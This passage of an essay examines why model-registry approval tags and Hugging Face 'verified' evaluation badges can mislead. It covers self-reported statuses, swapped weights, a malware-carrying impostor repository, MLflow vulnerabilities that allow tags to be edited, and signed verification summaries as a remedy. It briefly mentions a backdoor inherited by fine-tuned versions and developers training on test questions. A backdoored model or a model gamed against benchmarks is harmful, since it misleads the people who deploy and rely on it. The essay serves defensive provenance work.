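In February 2026 the company launched a replacement, which Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced. Scores now go into separate files in the model's repository, and the hub displays them on the model's page and on a leaderboard for each benchmark. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists four badges:

- "Verified" means that the score has a valid token, because the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, HF Jobs, with the testing software Inspect.
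- "Community" means that somebody proposed the score in a pull request that the model's publisher has not merged.
- "Leaderboard" links to the benchmark.
- "Source" links to evaluation logs or to an outside page.

The token is optional. A publisher can type in a benchmark, a task and a score, and the score will appear without the "verified" badge.

The announcement says that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced", but the stated condition doesn't support so strong a claim. A valid token shows where an evaluation ran and with which software, but only a second run can show that the score is reproducible. That run may need a particular grader. In Hugging Face's sample settings for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, OpenAI's o3-mini model grades the answers. If OpenAI withdrew o3-mini, nobody could repeat that evaluation exactly.

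The lack of a link to the weights is a bigger problem for determining a model's origin. The format has an optional field for the benchmark's exact version but none for the model's version or file hash. The token might contain that information, but Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe what the token contains.

Outsiders may not be able to check the token either. The sample token in the library begins with a header for HS256, a method that uses the same secret key to create and check tokens. If Hugging Face's real tokens use this method, only someone with the secret key can check them, and everyone else has to rely on the badge.

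Readers can partly make up for this by checking the repository's history. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the hub records who added or changed each score and when. If the weights changed after the score appeared, the score may describe an older version of the model. When the uploader leaves the test date blank, the hub uses the upload date, which can make an old test look recent.

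The absence of low scores on a model's page is weak evidence that the model is good. Publishers can hide scores or close a pull request that contains a low one. A benchmark's maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard, which removes its scores on that benchmark from the model's page.

A benchmark's leaderboard initially shows only base models unless its maintainers choose otherwise. Declaring a parent removes a fine-tune from that view, as it does with the hub's "Base only" filter, so a publisher who wants attention has a small reason to leave the field blank.

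Other sites use "verified" in almost the opposite sense. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers organizations that submit their results through an associated Hugging Face account a checkmark meant to show that the numbers "come straight from the source". In Hugging Face's old format, a score that came straight from the developer did not count as verified. A reader who sees the same word on both sites could easily mistake a developer's own score for an independent one.

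### How a status misleads

Many models get their approval status from the people who built them. Suppose an engineer at Fenmoor finishes fine-tuning heron-7b-chat the day before a deadline and types `validation_status:approved`. The tag would look the same if a colleague had added it after spending a week looking for faults.

A reader learns very little from a status that doesn't name the test, even if the status is true. Two teams at Fenmoor might both enter `pre_deploy_checks: "PASSED"`, one after confirming that the file loads and the other only after two weeks of trying to make the model reveal customers' private data.

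The registry stores only an address for the files, so Fenmoor could save corrected weights for version 3 at that address, and the version would still be "approved" although nobody had tested the new file. A customer could notice the change by comparing the file's hash with the `sha256` line, unless Fenmoor had updated that line too.

A moved alias causes a similar mix-up. If a consultant reports that "the champion version" passed a security review in March and Fenmoor moves the alias in April, a customer who loads the champion in May will get a model the consultant never saw.

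Old approvals can also take effect again. Suppose Fenmoor uses one of AWS's templates and approved version 2 in January and version 3 in April. In June, researchers find a backdoor in tern-7b that both versions inherited. Fenmoor rejects version 3, and the template immediately deploys version 2, which has the same backdoor but is still approved. AWS describes no expiry date for approvals that would have prevented this. Fenmoor would have had to use its lineage records to find and reject every affected version.

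Text labels are easy to copy along with the rest of a page. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Any statement about testing in the copied text would also have appeared on the fake page.

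The fake also looked popular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, though the numbers were almost certainly inflated. An organization badge would have been harder to imitate, because the hub attaches it to the account, so the impostor could not paste it into a model card.

### What MLflow's security flaws mean for its tags

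A tag is only as reliable as the control over who can write it. MLflow's open-source server has an optional login system. Without it, anyone who can reach the server over the network can probably edit its tags.

In 2026 researchers found serious flaws in MLflow's login system. One was that MLflow contained default login details that an outsider could use to act as the administrator, according to *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry published in February by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. This flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An administrator can edit any model's tags, so an attacker could have approved a dangerous model or removed a colleague's rejection. MLflow's instructions are for administrators to change the default password immediately after their first login.

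Three further entries describe flaws that would have affected a status less directly:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) reports that parts of the server stayed open even with the login system turned on. Outsiders could insert false activity data into experiments, and a reviewer who consulted those experiments might then have approved a model on the basis of invented evidence.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that users could overwrite files belonging to other users. Somebody could have replaced an approved model's weights and left the tag alone.
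- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could list every model version on the server. This exposed information, but it did not let anyone change a status.

MLflow fixed the first two of the three in version 3.10.0. Upgrading prevents new attacks through those routes, but it doesn't show whether somebody used them earlier. If Fenmoor ran an affected server, it would have to compare its old tags with a record kept elsewhere, such as a signed test report or a backup. A file hash saved outside the server on the day of approval would reveal whether the weights had been replaced since.

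### When a self-reported status is good enough

Inside a company, a self-reported status is often sensible. Setting a tag takes seconds, while an independent evaluation of a large model takes money, computing time and access to confidential files. A team may register dozens of experimental versions in a week, and if each one needed an outside checker, most would probably have no status.

Self-reporting also works reasonably well where people answer to each other. An engineer who approves a broken model will probably hear about it from the colleague who has to deploy it. That colleague can ask what "PASSED" meant, and the team can agree on a definition without recording it in the registry. The person who trained a model often knows its faults best, so their judgement can be worth more than a quick check by a stranger.

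Audit logs make it harder to approve a model carelessly or to deny having done so. Databricks' *List transition requests* describes a call that returns the open requests to move a model version to another stage, such as production. Each request includes the requester's username and the time of the request. A company can easily add a stronger safeguard by requiring one employee to request the move and another to approve it.

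Hugging Face makes a related argument for public scores. It admits that Community Evals will not stop developers from training on test questions, but says the system "makes the game visible" because people can see who reported each score.

These advantages are smaller for people further from the team. A customer usually can't read Fenmoor's logs, doesn't know the engineer, and can't easily find out what the team meant by "approved". Even a complete log shows only that a certain account changed a status at a certain time, and the approval entry would look the same if the engineer had never run the test.

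### Turning the status line into a signed result

SLSA, whose rules for build attestations were written for ordinary software, also defines a format called a verification summary. A checker examines a file and the evidence about it against a written policy, then signs a short statement of the outcome. Customers who trust the checker don't have to see the evidence, so a developer can prove that a check took place while keeping its suppliers or build process confidential. The format is already in use. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* shows a summary that the open-source tool Macaron issued for a Java software package.

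Suppose that Fenmoor hires Larkfield, an invented testing company, to compare the weights of heron-7b-chat with those of tern-7b. The line `verification_status: verified` could then give way to a signed result:

```
file:            store://fenmoor-models/heron-7b-chat/3/model.safetensors
file_sha256:     9f2c7a41e05b83d6c1f48a7e2b90d35f6ae8174cb2d903f75e61c08ab4d7f219
checker:         Larkfield
test:            parent-weights, version 2     (sha256 d40b6e17...)
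compared_with:   saltmarsh/tern-7b             (sha256 51ab09c4...)
result:          PASSED
checked_on:      2026-11-16
expires_on:      2027-11-16
signed_by:       checks@larkfield.example
```

The `test` line points to a document that defines a pass, for example a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between corresponding matrices. Including the document's hash in the signed result prevents Larkfield from quietly lowering the threshold afterwards. SLSA recommends including a hash of the policy but doesn't require it.

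Most of these lines have a direct equivalent in SLSA's format. SLSA's example includes the file's name and hash, the checker, the time of the check, the policy and the word "PASSED". The time has been optional since version 1.1, although a result without a date is much harder to use.

The format has no field for an expiry date or for the parent file. Larkfield could add both, since SLSA allows extra fields. But SLSA also requires software to ignore any field it doesn't recognize, so an ordinary checking tool would skip the expiry date and accept the result in 2030. Customers would do better to set their own limit, such as refusing any result that has no date or is more than a year old.

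A result's age matters more for some tests than for others. The similarity between two fixed files never changes, so Larkfield's comparison would become outdated only if somebody found a fault in the method. Security test results become outdated much faster because people keep inventing new attacks.

To use the result, a customer would follow roughly the steps that SLSA sets out for any verification summary:

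1. Check the signature against an identity that Larkfield supplied in advance.
2. Hash their own copy of the model and compare it with `file_sha256`.
3. Confirm that this signer is allowed to issue results in Larkfield's name.
4. Confirm that the address in the `file` line is the one they expected.
5. Confirm that the result is "PASSED" and that the test is the one they needed.

The hash ties the result to one file, so the result would not apply to replaced weights or to another version that an alias later points to. An exact copy under another publisher's name would have the same hash, so the customer also has to check the address.

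The result, like the record's `sha256` line, covers only `model.safetensors`, so Larkfield would have to list any other files its test depended on. A pass would also not show which model came first or what data Fenmoor used for fine-tuning.

SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection against a checker compromised by an attacker or a dishonest employee. Fenmoor is also Larkfield's paying client, which gives Larkfield some reason to be lenient. But the signed result identifies both model files and the test, so a customer with doubts can get the same files and repeat the comparison.
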